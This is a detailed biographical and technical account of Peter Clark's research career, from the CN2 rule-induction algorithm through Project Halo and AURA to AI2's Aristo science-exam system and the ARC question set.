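# Peter Clark: from machine learning and knowledge systems to Aristo and the leadership of AI2

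## Education and early machine-learning research: the CN2 algorithm (1984-1994)

Peter Clark is a British-trained computer scientist who has worked in artificial intelligence (AI) since 1985. With Tim Niblett he developed CN2, an algorithm that learns if-then rules from examples. Since 2013 he has led Aristo, a project that first aimed to pass school science exams, at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Paul Allen founded. Clark's own résumé gives his posts up to 2025:

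- 1985–1991: research scientist, Turing Institute, Glasgow
- 1991–1992: postdoctoral fellow, University of Ottawa
- 1992–1994: research associate, National Research Council of Canada
- 1994–1996: research fellow, University of Texas at Austin
- 1996–2010: research scientist at Boeing, and from 2004 associate technical fellow
- 2010–2013: senior research scientist at Vulcan, Paul Allen's company
- 2013 onwards: senior research director, AI2
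- 2022–2023: interim chief executive, AI2

AI2 appointed him to the chief executive's post again in March 2026.

These jobs fall on both sides of an old division in AI over where a program's knowledge should come from. On one side, people write the knowledge down. They may build an expert system, which gives advice in a narrow field by applying stored rules and facts, or a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. On the other side, the program learns from data. A language model, which matters for Clark's later work, is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words and that people can then use for other tasks. Clark started with rule induction, which means learning rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this class" from labelled examples. It lies somewhere between the two sides,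 because a machine finds the rules but a person can still read and correct them.

### The Turing Institute and Optimist

Clark earned a first-class degree in physics at Oxford in 1984 and a master's in information technology at Edinburgh in 1985, specialising in knowledge-based systems. He then joined the Turing Institute, which did both research and contract work for industry. While there he wrote a doctoral thesis for Strathclyde University, finished in 1991, on how an expert system and its user might reach a joint answer through argument.

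The thesis built on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* appeared in 1958. Early reviews were mixed, but the book became a classic and AI researchers later took up several of its themes, as Verheij recounts in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. Toulmin held that formal logic leaves out much of what happens in real arguments, and he proposed a layout with more parts. In an invented example, a geologist might reason that a survey shows a dome in the rock (the data), so the site probably (the qualifier) holds oil (the claim), because domes tend to trap oil (the warrant), as earlier wells have shown (the backing), unless the rock above has cracked (the rebuttal). This layout is attractive for an expert system because a user who disagrees with the conclusion can say which part is wrong.

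Optimist put the idea to commercial use. It advised geologists on whether a prospective oil site was worth pursuing. Clark lists himself as its principal investigator and developer, and dates its working life to 1989–1994. He presented it with M. Whyatt of the company Enterprise at a London meeting in February 1991. Wadge and Vidler (1992), reporting on the meeting in *Expert Systems*, described an unusual approach in which the system and user "argue" about the current evaluation of a prospect, with the system pushing for consistency with experts' decisions in earlier cases.

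Claude Sammut's page *Oil Exploration* describes an expert system that the Turing Institute built for Enterprise Oil in 1987–1988. Sammut led the prototyping phase. The prototype combined a tool for reasoning from past cases with a mock-up of the user interface, and the production version stayed in use for several years. Sammut does not name the system, but the client, the dates and the use of past cases all fit Optimist. Neither account reports whether the advice led to better drilling decisions. Wadge and Vidler concluded that expert systems in general were solving real geological problems but had not yet entered the mainstream of the field.

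### How CN2 works

Somebody had to supply an expert system's rules, and getting them out of experts was slow. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, offered a program that would extract short, readable rules from records of past cases, including records with mistakes in them. (Clark dates the algorithm to 1987, when the two first published on it.)

Two earlier families of algorithm had done well at this. Ross Quinlan's ID3 builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about an example's attributes that ends in a predicted class. Ryszard Michalski's AQ produces if-then rules. In their basic forms, both look for a description that classifies every training example correctly. When some examples contain errors ("noise"), this leads to overfitting, in which the description includes extra conditions that fit the errors but fail on new cases. ID3 had a simple fix,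 to stop growing the tree once further questions added nothing significant. AQ was harder to fix because it picks one "seed" example of a class and adds conditions until the rule excludes every example of the other classes, so a single mislabelled example can distort the rule.

CN2 keeps AQ's if-then form and its beam search, a search that follows several promising candidates at once. It drops the seed. Like ID3, it considers every possible next test and scores the results. The procedure runs as follows:

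1. Start with the empty condition, which every training example satisfies.
2. Form all the more specific conditions that one further test can produce, such as "age over 60".
3. Score each candidate by the mix of classes among the examples it covers.
4. Keep the best few (15 in the 1989 experiments) and drop the rest. Separately, remember the best candidate so far that also passes a test of statistical significance.
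5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the survivors until there is nothing left to specialise.
6. Add the remembered condition to the end of the rule list, with the commonest class among the examples it covers as its prediction. Remove those examples and return to step 1 with the remainder.

When no condition passes the significance test, the program ends the list with a default rule that predicts the most common class in the training data. To classify a new case, it goes down the list and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. Clark and Niblett point out that with a beam width of one, each search amounts to ID3 growing a single branch. In *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, Quinlan similarly described CN2 as sharing the core of the AQ family but building each condition by a method close to that of the tree learners.

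The score in step 3 is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of covered examples that belong to class i. It is 0 when all of them belong to one class and 1 when they are split evenly between two, so lower is better. Clark and Niblett chose entropy over percentage correct because it can distinguish between conditions with the same percentage. Suppose that, for each of two conditions, 70% of the covered examples belong to one class. If the remaining 30% are spread over three other classes for the first condition but all belong to one other class for the second, the second has lower entropy and ranks higher. This helps the search because a further test that removes the majority class would leave the second condition covering only one class.

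The significance test rejects rules whose apparent accuracy could be due to chance. It uses the statistic 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/eᵢ), where fᵢ is the number of examples of class i that the rule covers and eᵢ is the average number in a random draw of the same size. With two equally common classes, a rule that covers five examples, all of one class, scores 6.93, just above the 6.63 threshold for 99% significance. A rule that covers one example scores 1.39 and fails.

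### The 1989 experiments

Clark and Niblett tested CN2 on three sets of patient records from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. The lymphography data (148 patients, four classes) concerned the diagnosis of suspected cancer. The breast cancer data (286 patients, two classes) recorded whether the illness returned within five years of an operation, and the third set (339 patients, 22 classes) gave the site of a primary tumour. For comparison, they used ASSISTANT, a descendant of ID3 with tree pruning, to represent the tree family, and AQR, their own reconstruction of basic AQ, to represent the AQ family. They also ran a simple Bayesian classifier, which multiplies the probabilities of each attribute value given each class. They trained each program on a random 70% of the records, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results of five such runs.

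The table shows the percentage of test patients each method classified correctly. The figures in brackets are the size of the learned tree or rules, counted in nodes for trees and in single tests for rules.

| Method | Lymphography | Breast cancer | Primary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the commonest class | 56 (1) | 71 (1) | 26 (1) |
| ASSISTANT, pruned | 78 (36) | 68 (44) | 42 (52) |
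| AQR | 76 (76) | 72 (208) | 35 (562) |
| Bayesian classifier | 83 | 65 | 39 |
| CN2, 99% significance | 82 (12) | 71 (4) | 36 (19) |

CN2's clear advantage is the brevity of its rule lists. On lymphography it needed about eight rules with an average of 1.6 tests each, which a doctor could check in a few minutes. Clark and Niblett claim only that its accuracy is comparable to ASSISTANT's, which is a little generous for the tumour data, where CN2 trails by six points. On breast cancer, no program does appreciably better than predicting "no recurrence" for everyone, so those results reflect the data more than the programs. AQR was a weak baseline. Clark and Niblett concede that the comparison was in many ways unfair, because people rarely used basic AQ alone on noisy data, and that the fuller AQ15 system could reach results similar to CN2's.

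They also built two artificial datasets to control the noise, and CN2 did less well on these. With 10% of the values in the first dataset randomised, it scored 82% against 91% for pruned ASSISTANT. Most of the shortfall came from the default rule, as CN2's own rules were right 95% of the time when they applied. That accuracy suited a tool for helping experts put their knowledge into words, where each rule has to stand up to inspection.

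At 100% noise, when there was nothing left to learn, CN2 still produced rules containing 28 tests on the first dataset. Clark and Niblett calculated that the program could search 1,320 rules of three tests, each covering about a dozen training examples, and that among so many some would pass a 99% significance test by chance. On the second dataset, where each attribute had eight possible values instead of two, such rules covered too few examples to pass, and CN2 correctly found none. Clark and Niblett named a better significance measure as the most obvious improvement.

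### The 1991 revision

The improvement that Clark published two years later, with his Turing Institute colleague Robin Boswell, went to the scoring function instead. Clark and Boswell, in *Rule Induction with CN2*, argued that entropy pulls the search towards very specific rules, because a rule that covers hardly anything can easily look perfect. They replaced it with the Laplace estimate of a rule's accuracy on new cases:

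(correct + 1) / (covered + number of classes)

With two classes, a rule that covers one example and classifies it correctly has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. A rule that covers 1,000 examples and classifies 999 correctly has an entropy of about 0.011, so it ranks below the first even though far more examples support it. The Laplace estimate puts the rules in a more sensible order, scoring the first (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.667 and the second (999 + 1)/(1,000 + 2) = 0.998.

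The original CN2 would have rejected the one-example rule, which fails the significance test. But the five-example rule just passes at the 99% level, and entropy then ranks it above the rule with 999 successes. With a stricter threshold, the same problem arises for a slightly larger rule that just passes. The Laplace estimate fixes this by scoring the five-example rule at 0.857, below the rule with 999 successes. The significance test is then used only to decide when the program should stop looking for more rules.

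Clark and Boswell compared the two scores on twelve datasets, with 20 random splits of each. Laplace raised average accuracy by 6.4 percentage points and made CN2 about as accurate as C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3. But they ran both versions without the significance test that had protected the entropy version in 1989. On lymphography, entropy alone scored 71.5% and Laplace 79.6%, while the 1989 program, which combined entropy with the 99% test, had reached 82%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the splits and settings differed, but they suggest that part of the gain came from Laplace compensating for the missing test.

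The Laplace formula is limited because it assumes at the outset that all classes are equally likely. *Improved Estimates for the Accuracy of Small Disjuncts* reports experiments in which rules based on few examples had different error rates depending on how common their class was. Clark and Boswell noted that the formula is a special case of a more general estimate, by Bojan Cestnik, which can take each class's frequency into account.

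Their second change was meant to make the rules easier to understand. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. Clark and Boswell give the example of "if feathers = yes then class = bird" followed by "else if legs = two then class = human". The second rule is false when read alone, and an expert checking the fortieth rule in a list must keep the previous thirty-nine in mind. The revised program can instead learn rules for each class in turn. It removes only the covered examples of that class, so every rule is tested against all the counter-examples. If rules disagree about a new case, the program adds up the training examples behind each one and picks the class with the larger total.

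Unordered rules were also slightly more accurate, by 2.0 points over ordered ones and 1.5 over C4.5, though the second difference fell just short of the usual 95% significance level. The unordered sets were about twice the size of the ordered lists and four times the size of C4.5's trees. When Clark and Boswell pruned them to the size of the trees, their lead over C4.5 was not significant. The ordered version still overfit the breast cancer data, where it scored 65.1%, below the 71.3% achieved by always predicting the most common class.

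The Turing Institute offered copies of the program, by then rewritten in C, on request. According to Clark's résumé, the 1989 paper has more than 3,700 citations and CN2 is still widely used.

### Ottawa and the National Research Council

CN2 selects rules by their statistical fit to the training examples, without using any medical knowledge. When the examples are few or noisy, it can therefore accept a rule that any doctor would reject. In 1991 Clark moved to the University of Ottawa, where he and Stan Matwin worked on this weakness by using existing knowledge of a subject to steer the learner away from what Clark calls "clearly nonsensical" hypotheses.

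*Learning Domain Theories Using Abstract Background Knowledge* (Clark and Matwin, 1993) presents a method for learning a domain theory, the body of rules a program uses to reason about its subject. Much research at the time took such a theory as given and used it to help learn more. Clark and Matwin first fix the theory's structure, then treat general background knowledge as constraints on its parts. This narrows the search and lets a person explain the learned theory in terms of the background knowledge. They tested the method in economics, using as background knowledge a qualitative model, which records which quantities push others up or down but not by how much. A second paper from the same year, which ML Anthology lists as *Using Qualitative Models to Guide Inductive Learning*, took up the same theme.

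From 1992 to 1994 Clark worked on knowledge systems at Canada's National Research Council. There he built Electronic Trader, a prototype that used AI to detect arbitrage opportunities, where a trader can profit from price differences between markets. Canada's Export Development Corporation licensed it and used it in field trials.

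## Knowledge systems at Texas, Boeing and Vulcan (1994-2013)

In 1994 Clark moved to the University of Texas at Austin to work with Bruce Porter, whose group built large knowledge bases. CN2 learned rules for one decision at a time, such as which illness a patient has. Porter and Clark wanted systems that could answer many kinds of question about a subject, including questions the builders had not foreseen. Porter's group already knew how much labour this took. UT Austin's *Knowledge Representation & Reasoning* page dates the group's botany knowledge base to 1986–1994.

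Much of that work is repetitive. An engineer who has described how a root takes in water must start again to describe how a cell takes in sugar, although in both cases something enters through a barrier.

### Concept composition

In *Building Concept Representations from Reusable Components*, Clark and Porter (1997) proposed writing the shared parts of concept representations once, as components that the program combines as needed to answer a question. The paper won a best paper award that year at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

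Knowledge bases could already share knowledge through inheritance. Engineers arrange concepts in a hierarchy, and each concept takes on the properties of those above it, so a robin has wings because birds do. This works well for single properties but badly for a whole system of related things, especially when the same system applies to one concept twice. A house, for example, has one network that carries electricity and another that carries water. If "house" inherits from "network", the knowledge base does not keep the pipes separate from the wires.

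Clark and Porter therefore made each component a small theory about several interacting things. Their running example is bioremediation, the use of microbes to clean up pollution, which combines the components conversion, treatment and digestion. A mapping links the parts of the new concept to roles in the components. Roughly, the pollutant is what the conversion uses up, what the treatment acts on and what the microbes digest.

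Suppose someone asks what becomes of spilled oil after bioremediation. (The question is invented and the steps are simplified.)

1. The program sets up a scenario with placeholders for the process, the oil and the microbes.
2. It classifies each item as specifically as it can. The mapping makes the oil the food in a digestion.
3. It elaborates, which means looking for relevant facts in the components where the oil has a role. The digestion component supplies the fact that the eater breaks its food down into other substances.
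4. The new facts may allow further classification. If one of those substances feeds plants, the program can class it as a fertiliser and use whatever the knowledge base holds about fertilisers.
5. It stops when it can answer that the microbes have turned the oil into other substances, including a fertiliser.

The question controls how much the program builds, because working out everything that follows from a compound concept would usually take far too long.

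### The Knowledge Machine and knowledge patterns

The Knowledge Machine (KM) is Clark and Porter's language for writing such knowledge. In KM, a "frame" describes either a class, such as cells, or an individual, such as one particular cell. Each frame has slots for relations like "has part", and a slot can hold a rule for working out its value. KM alternates between classifying things and backward chaining, which starts from the value to be found and works back to facts that would supply it.

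Clark and Porter extended the idea of components to "knowledge patterns" with John Thompson, Clark's colleague at Boeing. While describing an experiment in space science, Clark, Thompson and Porter (2020) noticed that their axioms about connections in electrical circuits had much the same structure as those about optical systems. The technique is about two decades older than this version of their account. They write the common structure once, without mentioning electricity or light, and then state how its terms translate into each subject. This method also works for the house, since translating one network pattern twice gives separate axioms for the wires and the pipes.

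Ken Barker, Porter and Clark collected general components into a library that covers events such as "attach" and "penetrate" as well as physical objects, roles and properties. *Knowledge Entry as the Graphical Assembly of Components* (Clark, Thompson and colleagues, 2001) argued that people with no training in logic could build on such a library by joining components in a diagram. Its co-authors included Barker, Porter and Vinay Chaudhri of SRI International, a research institute in California. The resulting system, Shaken, was the basis of the group's entry in Project Halo.

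### Boeing

Clark joined Boeing's research division in 1996. He first worked on storing aircraft design knowledge in a "neutral" format that Boeing could reuse without depending on one software supplier. Between 1999 and 2001 he developed the Technical Expert Locator, which employees could use to find a colleague who knew about a given subject. It used Boeing's existing Aerospace Thesaurus, so nobody had to write a knowledge base for it. A thesaurus links related terms, which can help a search find an expert whose records use different words from the searcher's. According to Clark, the tool was in full use from 2001 to 2010 and was a primary means of finding expertise in the company.

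Boeing appointed Clark an Associate Technical Fellow, a senior technical rank, in 2004. By then he was working on language with his colleague Phil Harrison. In 2005 they and three others published a paper on entering knowledge in a restricted form of English. Its short sentences and fixed grammar give a program fewer ways to misinterpret the text, and the writer does not have to learn logic. In 2009 Clark and Harrison published work on extracting knowledge from text on a large scale and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Clark also led Boeing's part in several US government research projects, including Reading to Learn, a project for the military research agency DARPA.

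### The Halo chemistry pilot

Paul Allen's company Vulcan launched Project Halo in 2002. Its long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle" that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions, tutoring students and assisting researchers. Vulcan began with a six-month pilot based on Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, an exam American school pupils take to earn university credit.

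Three teams took part. SRI worked with Boeing, where Clark was principal investigator, and with Porter's group in Texas. Cycorp, which had spent years encoding common sense in its Cyc knowledge base, and the company Ontoprise formed the other two teams. Each team had four months to encode about 70 textbook pages on reactions in solution, chemical equilibrium and calculating quantities in reactions. Vulcan chose these topics partly because they require little reasoning about uncertainty or diagrams.

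*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) gives an example of how the SRI team's system reasoned. One exam question describes mixing solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide, and the system has to pick the true statement from five options.

1. KM establishes that both substances are ionic compounds, which consist of positive and negative ions. It therefore classifies the reaction as a metathesis reaction, in which two such compounds swap partners.
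2. The stored law for these reactions joins the positive ion of each compound to the negative ion of the other. The products are nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. A precipitate, by the stored definition, is a product that does not dissolve. The textbook's solubility table gives nickel hydroxide as insoluble in water, so KM classifies it as a precipitate.
4. The system picks the statement that nickel hydroxide will precipitate, and prints these steps as an explanation in English.

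The system combined general rules to answer this question, since nobody had stored an answer. It could use the law in step 2 only because it had classified the reaction in step 1.

After the four months, Vulcan sequestered the systems and released an exam of 100 unseen questions. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions from English into their systems' formal languages, and a panel checked the translations for hints. Three chemistry professors then marked the answers and, separately, the explanations.

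| Team | Correct answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, Boeing and Texas | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues equate 49% with a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, which some leading universities accept for credit. They call the comparison approximate because the pilot covered only part of the syllabus and did not deduct marks for wrong answers. Their system scored 70% on multiple-choice questions, its best result, and 35% on the free-form questions, which Vulcan had designed to push the systems beyond their limits.

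Many of the system's errors came from the people who encoded the chemistry. The SRI team had chemists summarise the textbook, but the knowledge engineers who put it into KM sometimes misunderstood it. They entered a rule that only positive ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist knows is false. They also assumed that any question calling for an ionic equation must concern chemicals in solution, but one exam question described a chemical heated to 300°C. In other cases the system had the knowledge but no way to use it. It represented both the subscript 3 and the coefficient 3 in 3HNO₃, but could not explain the difference.

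The explanations often had the wrong level of detail. Markers complained of repetition, and some of Cycorp's explanations ran to more than 16 pages.

*Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes a shared taxonomy of failures that the teams drew up to compare their systems. Some questions were too hard for all three. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut gives about 7.4, which would make the acid slightly alkaline. A good student would notice this and realise that the shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions in the water itself. A program would have to reason about the limits of its own method to do the same.

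Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, but the extra content gave it no measurable advantage on the exam.

The work was also expensive, at an estimated cost for each team on the order of $10,000 a page. At that rate, a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. The SRI team spent about 28 person-months on its 70 pages, or roughly eight working days per page, to encode some 150 laws and 65 terms. Barker and colleagues estimated that only 10–20% of their final knowledge base came from existing material, but they expected to reuse much of the more general new content in other subjects.

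### AURA

Barker and colleagues concluded that experts should enter the knowledge themselves, with better tools. Vulcan made this the aim of Halo's second phase, which began in 2004 and covered physics, chemistry and biology. SRI, Texas and Boeing built AURA, the system that performed best.

*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how a biologist would use AURA. The biologist opens the textbook inside AURA and marks the important words in a passage, and AURA suggests existing concepts to start from. The biologist then draws a diagram, for instance linking "cell" to "ribosome" with the relation "has part", which AURA translates into a logical rule that every cell has a ribosome. The biologist can also mark a property as sufficient for belonging to a class, so that, for example, AURA will classify any cell with a nucleus as a eukaryotic cell.

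Experts could also enter equations, tables and chemical reactions, but not diagrams from the textbook or procedures such as the steps for balancing a reaction.

Clark had developed KM, which did the reasoning. It suited this kind of user because it describes a class with a graph of a typical member, so the expert edits the same structure that the program reasons with. KM also fills in some details that experts leave out. If a chemist draws two water molecules and says they are the same one, KM matches up their ions too, even if the chemist never stated how many ions of each kind a water molecule has. These guesses can be wrong, but Gunning and colleagues found that they rarely were in practice.

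Clark's second contribution was the interface for asking questions in simplified English. One physics question is how far a car travels while it accelerates from 12 to 25 metres per second in six seconds. The user has to break this into five short sentences. The first is a statement that a car is driving, the next three give its starting speed, its final speed and the time taken, and the last is a question about the distance of the drive.

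AURA displays its interpretation as a graph for the user to check, then calculates the answer, 111 metres. If a sentence breaks the rules, AURA gives advice on rewording it.

Clark later added suggested questions to AURA, building on an early SRI prototype. When the system could not handle a question, it offered similar ones it could answer. By his account, the feature was critical to making AURA usable in trials with students in 2011.

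### The AURA evaluation

Vulcan hired an outside company, BBN Technologies, to run the main evaluation in 2008 and 2009. In each subject, one experienced AURA user with at least a graduate degree in the field built a knowledge base from part of a textbook. AP teachers then wrote new questions on the same material.

| Subject | Pages encoded | Share of AP syllabus | Correct on all new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
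| Biology | 44 | 23% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 36% |

(The physics figure comes from Gunning and colleagues' chart. Their text says that both biology and physics exceeded 40%.)

All three knowledge bases scored above 70% on the practice questions that the experts had while building them. Scores fell sharply on new questions, a weakness known as brittleness. The drop was worst in chemistry, where the expert had tuned the knowledge base too closely to the practice questions and some new questions needed procedures that AURA could not represent. AI specialists had reached 49% in chemistry in the pilot, although on a different exam and with questions that they had translated by hand.

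Even these scores depended on human help. Users dropped irrelevant details from the questions, added commonsense context and split each multiple-choice question into several. They also knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. Gunning and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on what ordinary users would achieve.

The evaluation gave more support to the idea that experts could do the encoding. After 20 hours of training and 120 hours of work, one newcomer's biology knowledge base answered 21% of a set of questions chosen to suit AURA's abilities. Another 180 hours raised this to 60%. An experienced user reached 60% in 120 hours, so practice with the tool made a large difference, though the comparison involves only two people.

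In a later trial, three biologists in India worked together to build a knowledge base that scored 75% on the full set of new biology questions, while the one the experienced user built alone scored 47%. Gunning and colleagues give only a qualified "yes" to whether the team outperformed the experienced user, because they worked under different conditions. But the trial is their best evidence that people outside the development team could build a good knowledge base.

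### The dispute over hand-built knowledge

AURA moved the work from knowledge engineers to subject experts, but the experienced biologist spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page. The resulting knowledge base still failed on more than half of the new questions.

Porter's Knowledge Systems Group at UT-Austin wrote on its *Project Halo* page that the pilot had proved that engineers could quickly build knowledge systems from existing technology. It also wrote that these systems did very well on hard, new questions, which is a generous description of a score of 49%. In *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the group stressed that the teams had only four months and did no further research. This fairly answers the charge that knowledge systems always take years to build, but not the objection about cost.

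Gunning and colleagues argued more convincingly that a program that reasons can produce answers nobody has written down, as AURA did for the car, while one that searches text cannot. They had decided against having AURA read the textbook automatically because they expected no automatic method to capture nearly as much detail as exam questions require. They planned instead for a larger team to encode an entire biology textbook while other researchers worked on the kinds of reasoning AURA lacked.

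### Vulcan and the planning of AI2

Clark left Boeing for Vulcan in 2010. He continued to work on AURA and a "hybrid" Halo prototype, and returned to text as a source of knowledge. In 2012 he published a paper with Harrison, Niranjan Balasubramanian and Oren Etzioni on constructing a knowledge base from the text of a biology textbook. The paper won a best paper award at a workshop on automatic knowledge base construction.

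In 2012 and 2013 Clark and others at Vulcan planned, staffed and launched AI2. AI2's *Peter Clark* page describes him as a founding member. He became a senior research director there in 2013 and took charge of Aristo, the successor to Halo.

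## Aristo: school science exams and reasoning with language models (from 2013)

Project Halo had left two problems unsolved. Entering knowledge by hand cost too much, and people had to translate or simplify each question before a program could answer it. When AI2 opened in 2013, Clark and Oren Etzioni, its first chief executive, restarted the work as Aristo, a name that suggests Aristotle as a child. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes the new requirements. The program had to answer questions exactly as examiners wrote them, take most of its knowledge automatically from text and rely heavily on machine learning. It would also start with elementary-school science instead of university-level chemistry.

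### Why school exams

The best-known test of machine intelligence is Alan Turing's from 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Clark and colleagues objected that nobody had settled the rules for the judges, that programs had fooled people with stock sentences, and that a pass-or-fail test cannot measure gradual progress. A science exam gives a score, mixes easy and hard questions, and lets researchers compare programs with pupils. It also comes from outside AI, so researchers cannot shape it to suit their own programs. The team chose the Regents exams, which New York State sets for its schools.

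Ernest Davis of New York University thought this was a poor choice. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), he pointed out that examiners leave out what every pupil already knows. No examiner asks whether a watermelon fits into a sandwich bag, but a program may well get this wrong. A program could therefore pass the exam while lacking the basic knowledge that people bring to science.

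Davis conceded that nearly all the questions in the grade 4 Regents test draw on everyday life, but found its physics thin and sometimes wrong. The expected answer to one question, which Clark had used as an example, is that a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road because there is less friction. Davis replied that once a wheel grips the road, extra friction hardly matters, and that a rough road slows the rider by jolting the bicycle up and down, so a pupil who knew this could lose the mark.

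### How Aristo answered a question

By 2019 Aristo combined eight solvers, separate programs that each score the answer options. One exam question asks what may cause infections, and offers mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances and climate changes. (Clark and colleagues report that the first three solvers below got it right. The later steps illustrate how the other methods apply to it.)

1. The retrieval solver searches 280 gigabytes of text, mostly from the web, for a sentence that shares words with both the question and an option. It finds "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection." The search engine's score for that sentence becomes the score for "microorganisms".
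2. The word-statistics solver measures how much more often two expressions occur close together than chance would predict.
3. A solver called ACME looks for a similar link, but goes through a bank of 5,000 scientific terms.
4. TupleInference, which Clark developed with his AI2 colleagues Tushar Khot and Ashish Sabharwal, uses short facts such as "microorganisms – cause – infection". It searches for the set of facts that best connects the question to an option. One fact is enough here, but the solver can also combine several.
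5. Multee retrieves sentences and judges how strongly they imply each option, giving more weight to the relevant ones.
6. Two solvers use the language models BERT, from Google, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT whose training used much more text. Each model receives the question, one option and up to ten sentences from the retrieval solver, and produces a score. It does this for all four options.

The eighth solver handles only questions about how a change in one quantity affects another, so it would not answer this one. For a question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when the iron melts, the solver retrieves the statement that particles move faster as their heat increases. It then matches "melted" to more heat and "faster" to the option "move more rapidly".

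The measure in step 2 is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that both expressions occur in the same ten-word window, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. Suppose "infection" and "microorganisms" each appear in one window in a thousand. By chance, they would appear together in one window in a million. If they appear together in 20 in a million, the ratio is 20 and the link is strong. The solver averages this measure over all pairs of expressions from the question and the option.

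The language models needed further training to answer exam questions. The team first trained them on almost 88,000 English comprehension questions from Chinese school exams, then on about 9,000 science questions.

Finally, Aristo has to combine scores that are on different scales. It first learns from past questions how to turn each solver's score into a probability that an option is correct. It then weights these probabilities:

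confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ βₛcₛ))

Here cₛ is the probability from solver s, βₛ is that solver's learned weight, and β₀ is a constant. Aristo picks the option with the highest confidence.

### The 2019 exam result

The table gives the percentage of unseen Regents questions that each solver answered correctly. It omits the eighth solver, which applied to too few questions to change the total. The grade 12 questions come from the state's biology exam.

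| Solver | Grade 8 (119 questions) | Grade 12 (632 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 66.6 | 41.2 |
| Word statistics | 69.1 | 47.0 |
| ACME | 67.7 | 41.6 |
| TupleInference | 61.4 | 35.4 |
| Multee | 68.9 | 56.0 |
| BERT solver | 86.6 | 75.5 |
| RoBERTa solver | 88.2 | 82.3 |
| Aristo (combined) | 91.6 | 83.5 |

Most of Aristo's success came from the language models. Combining the solvers added only four correct answers to the RoBERTa solver's 105 in grade 8, and eight to its 520 in grade 12. In his résumé, Clark credits "a combination of neural and structured reasoning approaches", which describes the system accurately but overstates the importance of the structured part.

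For comparison, Clark and colleagues cite 59.3%, the best score in a public competition on grade 8 science that AI2 ran in 2016. The competition used a different set of questions, so the 32-point gain is only approximate.

Davis had written that statistics over surface features could not solve such exam questions. The word-statistics solver, which relies almost entirely on such statistics, got more than two-thirds of the grade 8 questions right. This counts against Davis's prediction but supports the wider objection, since a program can evidently answer many questions correctly without much understanding.

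The scores cover only multiple-choice questions that need no diagram. Diagrams are common in the real exam. Over 13 years of grade 8 exams, only 38 of the 482 questions that asked for a written answer did not involve one. New York awards its "with distinction" level for scores above 85% on the whole exam, so Aristo's 91.6% would earn it only if the same standard applied to the part Aristo was tested on.

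Within those limits, the result held up fairly well. On exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began, Aristo scored 93.3% in grade 8. A version of the RoBERTa solver given only the answer options scored 37.8%, above the 25% expected from guessing but far below its score when it was also given the question.

In a harsher test, the team added four wrong options to each question, picking ones likely to confuse the model. Accuracy across all the question sets fell by more than 40 points. Further training on questions of this kind reduced the loss to about ten points, but the solver still made odd mistakes. For example, it correctly answered that the condition of the air outdoors is called weather, but got the question wrong when "gradient" was among the options.

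The milestone dates from 2019, not 2018 as Clark's résumé has it. GeekWire reported the announcement on 4 September 2019, and AI2 (2019) wrote in that month's newsletter that it had just unveiled the system. The system could not have existed in 2018, because it used RoBERTa and a version of BERT that Google released in May 2019.

Etzioni told GeekWire that nobody would have expected such progress even a year earlier. Clark was more cautious, and gave the example of a question about what happens if you pull the leaves off a plant. Aristo struggled with it because answering it requires imagining a changed situation.

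### The ARC question set

An exam average can hide the difference between questions a search engine can answer and questions that need more than search. A year before the Regents result, AI2 had built a question set to separate the two. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) presented this set, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* It contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for grades 3 to 9.

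They ran the retrieval and word-statistics solvers on every question. The 2,590 that both got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. A question about what a barometer measures is in the Easy Set because many web pages state that it measures air pressure. The Challenge Set includes a question about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but no sentence in the collection stated this, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near the wrong answer "hardness".

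The questions selected for the Challenge Set were hard for the systems of the time. The best system that Clark and colleagues tried on them scored 27.1%, which is within the 2.5-point margin of error of the 25.0% expected from guessing. Most of the systems scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy Set.

"Challenge" here means hard for two simple programs, not necessarily for children. Grade 8 questions make up 41% of both sets. Questions in the Challenge Set are not always good ones either, as one of the paper's two "typical" examples is the bicycle question that Davis had criticised.

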